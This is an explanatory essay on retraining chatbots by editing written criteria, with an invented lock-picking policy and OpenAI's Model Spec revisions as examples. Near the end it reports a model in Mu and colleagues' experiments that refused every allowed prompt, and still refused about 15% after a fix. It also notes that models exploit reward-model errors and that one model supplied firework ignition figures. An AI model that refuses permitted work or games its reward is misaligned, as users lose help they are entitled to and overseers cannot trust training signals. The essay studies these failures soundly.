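# Updating AI model behavior by editing written criteria instead of collecting new human comparisons

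## How human comparisons and written rules train a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from a first phase of training in which they learn to predict the next word in a vast body of text. A second phase, post-training, shapes which requests they answer and how. For this phase, developers need a way to indicate which responses are better. They can collect many thousands of comparisons in which people mark the better of two responses to the same prompt. They can also write down what a good response must do and have a second language model check responses against those criteria.

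The difference matters most when the developer changes the rules. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) assume that a developer will normally retrain its chatbot from time to time to match an updated set of rules. The developer still has the comparisons that people made under the earlier rules, but some of them may now favor the wrong response. It can pay for new comparisons, or it can rely on written criteria and edit those.

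### What the rules cover

A content policy sets out which requests and content the developer allows, while a behavior specification sets out how the model should respond, including its tone and the kind of answer each type of request gets. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI, who call the second document a "behavior policy", wrote simplified versions of both for their experiments. Their content policy covers four areas (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm) and divides each into categories. Their behavior specification assigns each category one of three response types: a hard refusal, a soft refusal or compliance. In a hard refusal, the model briefly apologizes and says it cannot help. A soft refusal is more tailored. If someone asks about methods of self-harm, for example, the model acknowledges the person's emotional state but still declines. Some categories exist only to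 mark the limits of what is forbidden. For instance, the model should comply when a user asks it to classify a hateful passage.

The two documents can change separately. A developer that finds its model's refusals preachy can rewrite the specification and leave the content policy alone.

Published documents of this sort tend to be broader than a list of unsafe categories. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) outlines the intended behavior of the models in its products, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a "formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic publishes a comparable document for Claude, which it calls a constitution. Lambert's post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), cautions that outsiders do not know how much effort developers put into making their models follow such documents. A mediocre specification could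 shape a model more than an excellent one if the developer put more effort into training the model to follow it.

To compare the methods, suppose a developer's old rule is to refuse all questions about picking locks. The developer decides this is too strict, since how locks generally work is common knowledge. Under the revised rule, the model explains how locks work and how people pick them in general, but declines step-by-step help with a named product. A user then gives the brand and model number of a padlock and asks how to pick it. The model could refuse, give full instructions for that padlock, or give a partial answer that explains the general technique but leaves out the product-specific steps. Under the old rule, only the refusal is correct. The revision makes the partial answer the only correct response, and full instructions remain wrong.

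The revision changes the content policy to allow general lock-picking, which was previously forbidden. It also adds a new kind of answer to the behavior specification. Like a soft refusal, this answer declines something, but it also gives real information.

### Training on human comparisons

Lambert traces the standard sequence to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI released in 2022. After the first phase, a model only continues text, so it may follow "What is the capital of France?" with a similar question about Germany. The developer therefore trains it on demonstrations, which are examples of questions with good answers. OpenAI used about 10,000 of them for InstructGPT. Under the old lock rule, a demonstration might pair a question about padlocks with a one-sentence apology.

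Next, developers collect preference pairs. A labeler reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response, sometimes also rating how strongly they prefer it. Developers usually discard the rating and keep only the choice. They ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. InstructGPT's comparisons covered on the order of 100,000 prompts.

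Labelers also work from written rules, which they receive as instructions. Mu and colleagues give a simplified example of instructions for rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, responses to requests that the model should refuse. A short apology with a statement of inability gets a 7, each undesirable trait such as judgmental language lowers the score by a point, and any response with forbidden content gets the lowest score. When the instructions leave gaps, labelers rely on their own habits. In one of the team's experiments, some labelers ranking answers about self-harm favored those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped people in other countries.

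The developer then fits a reward model to the pairs. This is usually a copy of the model from the demonstration stage, altered so that it puts out a single number for a prompt and a response. The usual link between those numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests:

$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}}$$

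Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the response that the labeler chose, $y_r$ the one the labeler rejected, and $r$ the reward model's score. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each an even chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels that people actually gave as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing

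$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs. If the chosen response already leads by two points, this penalty is about 0.13. If it trails by two points, the penalty is about 2.13, and training pushes hard to reverse the order.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would change nothing, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score. The label also omits the labeler's reason. Suppose a labeler under the old rule preferred a refusal to a partial answer about the padlock. The label records that the refusal won but not that a rule about locks was the reason, so the reward model might equally learn to favor short answers or apologies. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, make the general point that human judgments convey fine distinctions but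 blend many considerations, which makes it hard to know what the resulting reward will favor.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and score. It writes responses to a fresh set of prompts (again about 100,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for straying too far from the starting point:

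$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

In this expression, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, $D_{KL}$ measures how much the two models' response distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a model trained to maximize the reward score without this penalty ends up exploiting the reward model's errors.

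Training recipes have grown since 2022. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, uses about a million demonstrations and a million preference pairs, followed by a round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Several recent recipes train specialist models and merge their skills into one model. Some shortcuts, of which direct preference optimization is the best known, skip the separate reward model and train directly on preference pairs. Language models now write much of the data, but Lambert reports that leading companies still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

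### Training on written criteria

The second route also uses reinforcement learning, but the score comes from criteria that people write. Each criterion is a test that a response passes or fails, or meets to some degree. A language model instructed to act as a grader applies these tests to the response. A formula turns the grader's judgments into a number, called a rule-based reward, and training raises that number as it would raise a reward model's score.

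*RubricArmor* (2026) uses the simplest formula. The grader marks each of $m$ criteria 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and the reward is the fraction passed:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} v(x,y,c_i)$$

where $v(x,y,c_i)$ is the mark for criterion $c_i$. The more general form in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) multiplies each criterion's score by a weight before adding them up. Weights can also be negative, for things that a response should avoid. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) divides the weighted total by the sum of the positive weights, so that a response which meets every positive criterion and none of the negative ones scores exactly 1.

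For the padlock question, a developer might write four criteria under the revised rule:

1. The response explains in general terms how such locks work and how people pick them.
2. The response gives no step-by-step instructions for the named product.
3. The response tells the user which part of the request it will not help with.
4. The response does not criticize the user for asking.

A good partial answer passes all four criteria and scores 1. A polite refusal fails only the first and scores 0.75. Full instructions that open with a general explanation pass the first and the fourth and score 0.5. The developer wants this order. But suppose someone decides the explanation is the main point of the revision and triples the weight of the first criterion. The refusal now scores 3 out of 6 and the full instructions 4 out of 6, so training would prefer the dangerous answer to the unhelpful one,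 even though the wording of the criteria hasn't changed.

Sets of criteria vary considerably in size and origin. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which covers medical and scientific questions, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt from a reference answer and labels each one essential, important, optional or pitfall. Some criteria are almost mechanical to check. Lambert reprints a set for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition, where one criterion is that the response contains exactly five. Another is that its language stimulates curiosity, which leaves the grader far more to decide.

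To cover a whole behavior specification, Gaebler and colleagues had a Claude model translate Anthropic's constitution into criteria, then revised the list over several passes, ending with 329. Each criterion had to describe a single behavior, with a higher score always meaning more of it, so overly harsh feedback and overly soft feedback became separate items. Some behaviors can't be identified from a single response. For example, agreement with a user may be flattery or honest judgment, so the grader for that criterion also saw how the model answered when the prompt left out the user's opinion. The team used 89 of the criteria in its experiments. It set the starting weights by having the models under test rank sample responses and fitting a weighted sum that predicted the rankings. It then trained the model to imitate the highest-scoring of several responses to each prompt, without using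 reinforcement learning.

Written principles can also supply the training data for a reward model, instead of serving as a rule-based reward. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model reads a principle and decides which of two responses fits it better. The resulting preference pairs train a reward model in the ordinary way. The principles replace the labelers, but the reward model still infers a standard from examples, whereas a grader reads the wording each time it scores a response. Developers can also combine written rules with human comparisons, as Mu and colleagues do when they add a rule-based reward to the score of a helpfulness reward model.

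### What the lock-picking revision would change

With human comparisons, the developer would rewrite the labelers' instructions and replace any demonstrations in which the model refuses general questions about locks. The developer would also remove or correct old pairs in which labelers preferred a refusal to a partial answer. Labelers would then compare new responses to add pairs that favor a partial answer over a refusal and pairs that favor it over full instructions. Finally, the developer would retrain the reward model on the corrected data and repeat the reinforcement learning.

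With written criteria, the developer would delete the test that rewarded refusing, write tests like the four above, and choose their weights. General questions about locks would need a slightly different list, since they contain nothing the model should decline. Someone would check the grader's verdicts on a few sample answers of each kind, and the developer would then repeat the reinforcement learning with the new reward.

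With either method, the model has to produce some partial answers before labelers or a grader can favor them. A model that has learned to refuse every question about locks will rarely give partial answers on its own, so the developer may need to write a few or instruct the model to attempt them. New labels and edited criteria affect the model already in use only after that training is complete, unless the developer has built the model to read the policy text along with each request.

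## The argument for editing rules, stated premise by premise

Mu and colleagues start by observing that safety guidelines change as models become more capable and people use them differently, and that relabeling old data or collecting new comparisons each time is slow and expensive. They designed rule-based rewards so that editing the criteria would replace most of that work.

The idea predates rule-based rewards. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gave four motives for replacing human labels about harm with a model's judgments based on about ten written principles. The last was to shorten development, since a developer could change its objective without collecting new human labels. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) made a similar case for having GPT-4 read an online platform's content policy and label material accordingly. OpenAI said each policy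 change would take hours instead of months. Lilian Weng and Andrea Vallone, two of the three authors, later worked on rule-based rewards.

When OpenAI announced that method, Weng, its head of safety systems, told VentureBeat that staff spend a lot of time discussing the nuances of a policy and "by the end, the policy may have already evolved". Labels gathered in the meantime may then be wasted. But editing criteria cannot shorten the discussion, because people still have to agree on the new policy before anyone can write it into a grader's instructions. Mu and colleagues do not address this delay, because they assume that the discussion has already produced a finished content policy and behavior specification.

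### The five premises

In OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the post that accompanied the paper, the conclusion is that developers can update these rewards quickly by changing or adding rules, "without the need for extensive retraining". Nobody at OpenAI set the reasoning out as a formal argument, but it needs five premises:

1. Revising the rules makes some existing preference labels wrong.
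2. The developer can state the wanted behavior as rules that a grader can apply.
3. The grader scores responses by the revised text.
4. Training on the revised reward produces the revised behavior without damaging other behavior.
5. The whole process costs less money and time than collecting new comparisons.

A premise can hold for one revision and fail for another, and the consequences depend on which premise fails. If a revision leaves the old labels correct, the developer has no reason to replace them. If the grader keeps rewarding refusals to answer questions about locks after the edit, or if training makes the model careless about other dangerous requests, the developer saves work but gets the wrong behavior. If the edit works but checking it takes as long as labeling would have, the developer has saved no time.

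### What "updated" can mean

A developer that reports an update may mean that the written criteria, the training reward, or the model people use has changed. The model can change months after the criteria do.

OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec to describe behavior up to about three months ahead, and warns that training may lag behind changes to the document. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how closely six OpenAI models followed the document by having GPT-5 Thinking grade their responses to 596 short conversations. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe attributed part of the rise to changes OpenAI made to the document after training the older models, and part to real improvement.

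Changing the reward requires rewriting the grader's instructions as well as the document and, in Mu and colleagues' method, refitting a small set of weights, which takes a couple of minutes on a standard laptop. A general explanation of how locks work would then score higher than a refusal, but the chatbot would keep refusing until it was trained further with the new score.

OpenAI's phrase about retraining is true of the reward. The grader is a fixed language model that doesn't need retraining, whereas a legacy reward model would have to be refitted to new preference pairs. The chatbots in Mu and colleagues' experiments still learned the rules through further training, first by imitating sample responses that the rule-based reward had helped to select and then through reinforcement learning. The experiments therefore don't support reading the phrase to mean that a chatbot needs little retraining.

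Confusing the time needed to edit a text with the time needed to change a model makes the argument look stronger. Suppose that collecting new comparisons takes six weeks, editing and checking criteria takes two days, and training and testing take four weeks with either method. Editing is then 21 times faster up to the start of training, but users notice a difference after 30 days instead of 70, which is a little over twice as fast and still a useful improvement.

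Readers could make the same mistake about OpenAI's "months to hours" claim for content moderation. GPT-4 was given the policy each time it labeled content, so an edit took effect immediately. But for large volumes, OpenAI suggested training a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels, and that model would keep applying the old policy until someone retrained it. Bai and colleagues made a weaker claim, since Constitutional AI removes the need for new human labels about harm but still requires retraining.

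### Whether the wanted behavior can be stated as rules

Premise 2 has to hold before graders or training matter, because a developer that cannot write the rule has nothing to edit. One of Mu and colleagues' criteria is that a refusal contains a short apology. A grader can check this from the response alone, and people will rarely disagree about the answer. If the developer later decides that apologies sound insincere, it can penalize them instead of rewarding them.

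No comparable sentence defines a good essay. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) reports that agreement among readers using a Korean writing rubric, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for the total score but only 0.41 for creativity of content and 0.23 for natural phrasing. Essays by language models outscored those by students, and two formal criteria accounted for 45% of the gap. A model trained on the total score could therefore earn much of its reward through formal polish.

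Mu and colleagues concede that explicit rules are harder to define for subjective tasks, such as writing a high-quality essay. They propose using a rule to ban slang, for example, and a reward model trained on human comparisons to score overall coherence. Editing the rules then changes only the parts of the task that they cover. A developer could revise its position on slang by editing a sentence, but would need to collect new comparisons to revise how coherence is judged.

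The early case for human comparisons rested on behavior that people can "recognize" but cannot define. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on such behavior. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback on pairs of short clips, although they did not see how to write a reward that would produce one. But the reward they couldn't write was a formula over the robot's observations and actions, not a description in words. In their main experiments, contractors learned what to look for from a description of one or two sentences, and a language model can now read such a description too.

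It is harder to show that criteria written in ordinary language capture everything that drives people's preferences. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this using 317 million real judgments on 2.8 million texts, including accepted papers, merged code and upvoted stories. It compared a predictor that used only written criteria and automatic checks with one that also learned directly from the texts and judgments. The criteria and checks captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but 61% to 85% in humor, creative writing and peer review.

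Longer lists of criteria, better wording and stronger judges each failed to close the gap. For stories on a Reddit writing forum, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the chance of ranking a preferred story above another from 61% to 67%, close to the estimated ceiling for criteria. The predictor trained on the stories themselves reached 79%, and Spangher and colleagues estimated that it would still reach about 73% without misleading clues. Two annotators who read texts that scored too low on the criteria could often name what the texts had in common, such as novelty or a twist, but found it hard to describe further.

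Most of these tasks had little to do with content policies, although a few involved predicting which posts Reddit forums had removed. The criteria did best where experts picked winners and worst where crowds voted. A small group usually writes a content policy, so applying one is probably closer to the expert case. In most tasks, the direct predictor also learned from thousands of past judgments, which a developer doesn't have for a rule it has just adopted.

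A study of legal work looks worse for written criteria. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work at three quality levels for 30 tasks. Fifty-one lawyers either scored the work against expert-written criteria or compared it in pairs. The comparisons favored the higher level 67% of the time, and the criteria scores did so 54% of the time. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, while scoring took 4.7. However, about two-thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. The team had also created the quality levels by telling the model how much depth, precision and nuance to show, so the difference could be put into words, and the supplied criteria may have tested for other things.

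In the VentureBeat interview, Weng answered doubts about rules by saying that human labelers need them too. People who are asked only which response is safer give poor data, so the developer narrows the instructions until they become "the same rules we give to a model". This argument is especially strong for revisions. Labelers may share an unspoken sense of good prose, but they cannot guess that the developer has decided to allow general questions about locks. The developer has to tell them in words, which a grader can also read. The argument is weaker where the instructions leave gaps that experienced people would fill sensibly and a grader would not.

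### Discovering the rule by reading drafts

Looking at responses can also show people what the rule should be. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool that suggests criteria and collects their grades on sample outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to revise those criteria, and some went back and changed earlier grades. The researchers call this criteria drift and conclude that people cannot fully settle their criteria before seeing outputs.

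The lock-picking rule could easily need this kind of correction. One of its criteria forbids step-by-step instructions for the named product. A draft could pass while giving complete instructions for "padlocks of this type", as long as it didn't mention the brand. A reviewer who saw that draft beside a safer one would notice the gap at once, even if nobody had thought of it when writing the criterion.

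Drafts can mislead too, because a rule rewritten to fit ten of them may not fit any others. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) describes domain experts and lay users who also changed their criteria after seeing outputs, and it leaves open whether they had found real requirements or were reacting to those particular outputs.

Still, this kind of discovery doesn't require tens of thousands of comparisons. In OpenAI's moderation procedure, policy experts label a small number of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same ones from the policy text alone. The experts then use the disagreements to find and rewrite ambiguous wording. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* describes drawing new criteria from pairs of responses during training. Some of these criteria rewarded evidence, and others penalized needless lists and detail. Both methods use examples to improve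 the rules, so a developer can learn from drafts and still train on written criteria. But they call into question Mu and colleagues' assumption that deliberation ends before the engineering starts.

### Revisions that remain hard to write down

Some changes of tone are easy to state, such as a ban on criticizing the user, but it is harder to state what would make the model wittier or its prose more alive. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) separates fairly checkable standards, such as readability and fidelity to the prompt, from taste in style and tone. Among technically competent outputs, experts' rankings increasingly reflected individual taste. New comparisons would not settle these questions of taste either, unless the developer first decided whose taste should count.

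Other revisions are hard because one quality depends on another. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) criticizes weighted sums of separate criteria for treating qualities as independent, when in fiction a character's psychology shapes the logic of the plot. The lock rule has a milder form of this problem, because how much general explanation is safe depends on how closely the explanation fits the particular padlock. A developer can write extra criteria for the combinations it foresees, but each exception makes the list longer.

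The hardest revisions concern judgment across a whole task. OpenAI does not expect explicit rules to cover everything that matters, and its examples include communicating uncertainty well and tracking a user's intent over time. For gray areas, the Model Spec lists considerations to balance and gives sample responses to hard cases. Rewording one of those lists is as easy as changing a rule about apologies, but a grader has much more to decide when applying the list.

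## When human preference labels go out of date

The argument for editing rules starts from the premise that changing a rule makes some existing preference labels wrong. How many labels become wrong depends on which rule changed and which responses the labelers compared.

### Stale labels, noisy labels and old responses

A preference label is stale if a careful reader of the old rules would have agreed with it but a careful reader of the revised rules would prefer the other response. For example, a user might ask how lock picking works in general, and a labeler following the old rule on locks might prefer a refusal to a clear explanation. The labeler applied that rule correctly, but the revised rule allows the question, so the explanation should now be preferred.

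A noisy label was wrong from the start, perhaps because the labeler misread the instructions or clicked the wrong response. Revising the criteria can make such a label correct. For example, a labeler who forgot the old lock rule and chose the explanation because it was useful made a mistake at the time, but that choice is correct under the revised criteria.

Noise and staleness affect a reward model differently. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a share $q$ of otherwise similar pairs favors a refusal over an explanation, the scores that fit those labels best satisfy

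$$r(\text{refusal}) - r(\text{explanation}) = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If one label in five is wrong at random, the right response still wins 80% of the time and leads by about 1.4 points. More labels of the same quality make that estimate steadier. But stale labels about a single rule tend to err in the same direction, so adding more of them only reinforces the wrong ranking in the reward model.

A label can also lose value while remaining correct, because the model has changed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 that reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". A label that favors a plain ending over a teaser is still correct, but it is less useful for training now that the model writes fewer teasers. The developer would learn more from comparisons of the current model's responses, which labelers could make under the same rules. Discarding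 labels by date would therefore throw away many that are still correct.

### What the lock revision does to 100,000 pairs

Suppose, using invented counts, that the developer has 100,000 preference pairs, of which 1,000 concern picking locks. Of the 1,000 prompts, 500 are general questions and 400 ask about a named product. In the other 100, the user announces a planned burglary, and the developer's other rules still forbid any help with that.

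Suppose also that the developer now considers it unacceptable to refuse a general question. Refusing a request about a named product is no longer the right answer either, but the developer tolerates it as second best because it is safe. Each pair then falls into one of four groups.

| Effect of the revision | Pairs (invented) | What the pairs contain |
|---|---:|---|
| Unaffected | 99,100 | 99,000 pairs on other subjects, and 100 in which a refusal beat instructions for a burglary |
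| Reversed | 200 | A refusal beat a general explanation |
| Both responses now unacceptable | 300 | A polite refusal of a general question beat a preachy one |
| Newly wanted answer missing | 400 | A refusal beat full instructions for a named padlock |

Only the 200 reversed labels are strictly out of date. In the 300 pairs of refusals, the polite response is still better than the preachy one, so the labels are correct, but the developer no longer wants either response. A reward model learns from a pair only which response should score higher, so changing the labels can't teach it that both are bad.

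Flipping the labels on the 200 reversed pairs makes them favor explanations over refusals, as the revised rule requires. Relabeling can't improve the 400 pairs about named products, because they compare a refusal with full instructions and include no partial answer. Their labels are already correct, since the refusal is still better, and flipping them would reward the most dangerous response.

For each of these prompts, the labels establish only that

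$$r(\text{refusal}) > r(\text{full instructions})$$

The labels fit equally well whether a partial answer scores above both other answers, between them or below both. The developer wants the partial answer on top, but the reward model has to extrapolate its score from other pairs. The corrected labels on general questions might raise that score, while the labels against full instructions might lower it for any answer that discusses a particular padlock. To teach the order directly, someone has to produce partial answers and put them into pairs.

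An old dataset may well contain no partial answers. When Mu and colleagues collected human-labeled data, labelers sampled four responses to each prompt and tried to spread out their ratings. Under the old lock rule, a labeler could do this with a good refusal, a wordy one, a preachy one and a set of forbidden instructions. Labelers also supplied an ideal response for each prompt, which the team used as a demonstration, but for a question about locks this would have been another refusal.

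*The Realignment Problem* uses an AI judge to relabel old preference data. It sorts pairs of answers into those to reverse, those to suppress and those to keep, but has no separate category for a kind of answer that is missing from the data.

### How OpenAI's revisions would affect older labels

Outsiders can see which rules changed, but they have to infer what happened to the labels because developers seldom publish their preference data. OpenAI makes rule changes easier to track than most developers do by publishing successive versions of its Model Spec. It announced at least five revisions between September 2025 and October 2026.

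The revision closest to the lock example is the move from refusals to "safe completions", which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the earlier policy on illicit behavior as effectively binary, with the model refusing outright if a prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or looked too much like one that did. The revised policy restricts responses that would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. A user who asks which strategies work best for car thieves can now get a broad overview of commonly known methods. The model must still refuse if the user states a clear intent to do harm, even when the information itself would be allowed.

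Yuan and colleagues do not say how this affected older preference labels, but some effects are easy to infer. Any label that favored a refusal over a general overview of car theft would now be reversed. Pairs that compared a refusal with detailed instructions would keep their order, but neither response would be the overview that is now wanted.

Other labels would become wrong because they are too permissive. Yuan and colleagues describe a request for the exact current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3, trained to refuse or comply according to the user's apparent intent, supplied the figures. When the team reworded the request to sound slightly more suspicious, o3 refused. GPT-5 declined to give the figures even for the innocent wording, and pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data instead. A labeler working under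 the old approach might well have judged the innocent version harmless and preferred the full answer to a refusal, and that label would now be wrong. A developer therefore couldn't correct the category by flipping every label that favored a refusal, and would have to check what each response contained.

Written criteria from the same period would need changing too. In Mu and colleagues' example rules, answering any part of a request counts as complying, and complying is unacceptable wherever the specification calls for a hard refusal, so a safe overview of car theft would fail. OpenAI's post *From hard refusals to safe-completions* presents safe completions as a step beyond the rule-based rewards OpenAI had developed for GPT-4.

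OpenAI may have had relatively few human labels to correct, because its safety training for o3 already used a language model that read the policy and filtered out unsafe examples. A developer that had relied on human comparisons throughout would have a bigger problem. The dates of public documents are only a rough guide to when labels went out of date. The release notes list the Model Spec's change of refusal style under September 12, 2025, about a month after Yuan and colleagues described the method as part of GPT-5.

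The October 27, 2025 revision covered conversations that are harder to pick out of a dataset. OpenAI extended its self-harm guidance to signs of delusions and mania, asking the model to acknowledge a person's feelings without reinforcing false beliefs. A new section discouraged language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI doesn't discuss the labels here either, but a labeler who compared two replies to a lonely user could reasonably have chosen the more affectionate one, even if it encouraged the user to treat the chatbot as a replacement for friends. Such labels would be scattered among ordinary chats about relationships and daily life, so a developer that searched only its safety data for stale labels would miss them.

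In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, including that the model should refuse to take part in violent immersive roleplay with them. A label that favored a vivid fight scene over a tamer one may still be right for an adult but wrong for a 15-year-old. If the prompt gives no sign of the user's age, nobody can tell which applies. The developer would need a separately labeled version of the pair for each age group. This is again an inference, but it shows that a revision can make a label incomplete without making it wrong for everyone.

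The most extensive rewrite may have made fewer old labels out of date than any of these. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company also dropped most of the style rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. The deletions included whole sections instructing the model to love humanity and to be curious.

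Deleting a rule removes the reason for a label but doesn't reverse the label. If a labeler chose the more curious of two replies, nothing in Mowshowitz's account suggests that the duller reply is now better. Some deletions don't mean that OpenAI wants different behavior. For example, OpenAI says earlier models were advised to show their work before answering problems that involve calculation, but newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning. A label that rewarded shown work would therefore still be correct. The amount of text that changes is a poor guide to the number of stale labels, because one new sentence about car thieves could reverse more labels than the deletion of several pages on style.

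### Whether a small share of labels matters

In the invented dataset, the 200 stale labels make up 0.2% of the total, and even all 900 affected pairs make up less than 1%. The other 99% may not outweigh them in training. A reward model that got all 200 pairs wrong could still agree with the revised rules on 99.8% of the dataset, so a developer that checked only average accuracy would not notice the problem.

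For their comparison with human feedback, Mu and colleagues added human safety labels to a much larger set of comparisons about helpfulness. The safety labels made up only about 1% of the reward model's data, but they were enough to make the chatbot refuse too much. After the first round of reinforcement learning, it refused every prompt in the evaluation set that it should have answered. It also got a perfect safety score, because refusing every request kept it from producing anything unsafe.

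The team traced the problem to the mix of responses. For prompts that the model should refuse, the data contained plenty of highly rated refusals. For prompts that it should answer, the instructions did not specify how often labelers should include a refusal, and only a third of the data included a bad example. As a result, the data had three times as many refusals that deserved a high score as refusals that deserved a low one. The reward model then scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, so refusing became an easy way for the chatbot to earn reward.

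The labelers were following current rules and had been doing similar work for several months, so the incident is not direct evidence about outdated labels. The model would have failed even if every label had been correct, because too few comparisons had a refusal as the less preferred response. The incident does show that the other 99% of the data may do little to offset problems in the safety data. The helpfulness comparisons contained no requests for unsafe content, so the reward model probably learned how to score refusals mostly from the safety data.

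Likewise, the reward model may learn a lot about clear writing and accurate facts from the 99,000 pairs on other subjects, but very little about whether to explain lock picking. If the few pairs that address that question all favor refusing, they can be enough to make the reward model favor refusing too.

Adding new labels without removing the old ones may not be enough either. Suppose the developer keeps the 200 stale labels and collects 100 new ones that favor an explanation over a refusal. If the reward model treats all these prompts alike, refusals still win two-thirds of the comparisons and lead by $\ln 2$, or about 0.7 points. The developer would need more than 200 new labels for explanations to score higher. If it deleted the stale labels first, only the 100 new ones would remain, and they all favor an explanation. In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of how language models can keep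 learning, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) say more generally that methods for updating a model's preferences have to reweight old preferences instead of treating them all as equally reusable.

Reinforcement learning can then turn a modest lead into a strong habit. With the penalty for straying from the starting model, the best achievable balance between two responses is

$$\frac{\pi(\text{refusal})}{\pi(\text{explanation})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{refusal})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{explanation})} \times e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

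where $\Delta r$ is the refusal's lead in the reward score. Suppose the model starts out refusing 20% of general lock questions and explaining in the other 80%. With a lead of $\ln 2$ and $\beta$ set at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a refusal by 32, and the model ends up refusing 89% of the time. The numbers are again invented, and real training seldom reaches this ideal balance exactly. Still, a reward model that is only mildly wrong can produce a chatbot that is wrong most of the time.

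The affected share also depends on whether the developer counts all preference pairs or only those about safety. Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts sampled from ChatGPT traffic, and more than half concerned illicit wrongdoing. Revising the policy on illicit wrongdoing might affect a large part of the safety-related pairs but only a tiny fraction of all pairs.

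Not every stale label does harm. A few stale labels among many fresh ones on the same question would have little effect, and a revision that only clarifies the wording may leave every label correct. Mu and colleagues trained one model on outdated safety data, and it refused too often, but a single case can't show how many stale labels it takes to cause harm.

The 1% incident was fairly simple to fix. For every prompt that the model should answer, the team replaced one of the weaker responses with a refusal from a hand-compiled list of about 50, then retrained the reward model. The new chatbot no longer refused everything, but human evaluators found that it still refused about 15% of allowed prompts, compared with about 2% for a model trained only on helpfulness data. A stock list worked because refusals are much alike. It wouldn't work for the 400 pairs about named padlocks, because each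 partial answer has to fit the product in the question and leave out the right details.

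## How an edited rule changes the training reward

Mu and colleagues train their reward model only on comparisons about helpfulness and handle safety with a separate score computed from written rules. A developer that uses this method and changes its policy on locks has no old refusals to find among its preference pairs. It has to change the rule-based score, and the amount of work depends on which part of the rule it edits.

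### From a written rule to a score

The smallest unit is a proposition, a statement about a response that is either true or false. Examples are "the response contains a short apology," "the response criticizes the user," and "the response answers at least part of the request." Mu and colleagues wrote 21 propositions. They split the rules this finely because language models were more accurate at judging one narrow statement than at rating a response against a whole policy.

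Each response type has its own ranking rules because a trait that is wanted in one type can be a flaw in another. For example, a soft refusal should encourage the user to seek professional help, but a hard refusal should not. The rules sort responses into five classes according to which propositions are true of them. An ideal response has all the wanted traits and none of the unwanted ones. The other four classes are responses with minor style flaws, coherent responses of the wrong kind (such as refusing an allowed request), responses that don't follow from the conversation, and responses with forbidden content.

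The grader then checks each proposition. Its prompt describes the content policy and the behavior specification, includes a few sample judgments, and limits the answer to yes or no. The probability that the grader assigns to "yes" is called a feature, so a 90% probability of an apology gives a feature value of 0.9. The team chose a large model trained only to be helpful as the grader because it labeled forbidden content more precisely. Smaller graders made many more mistakes.

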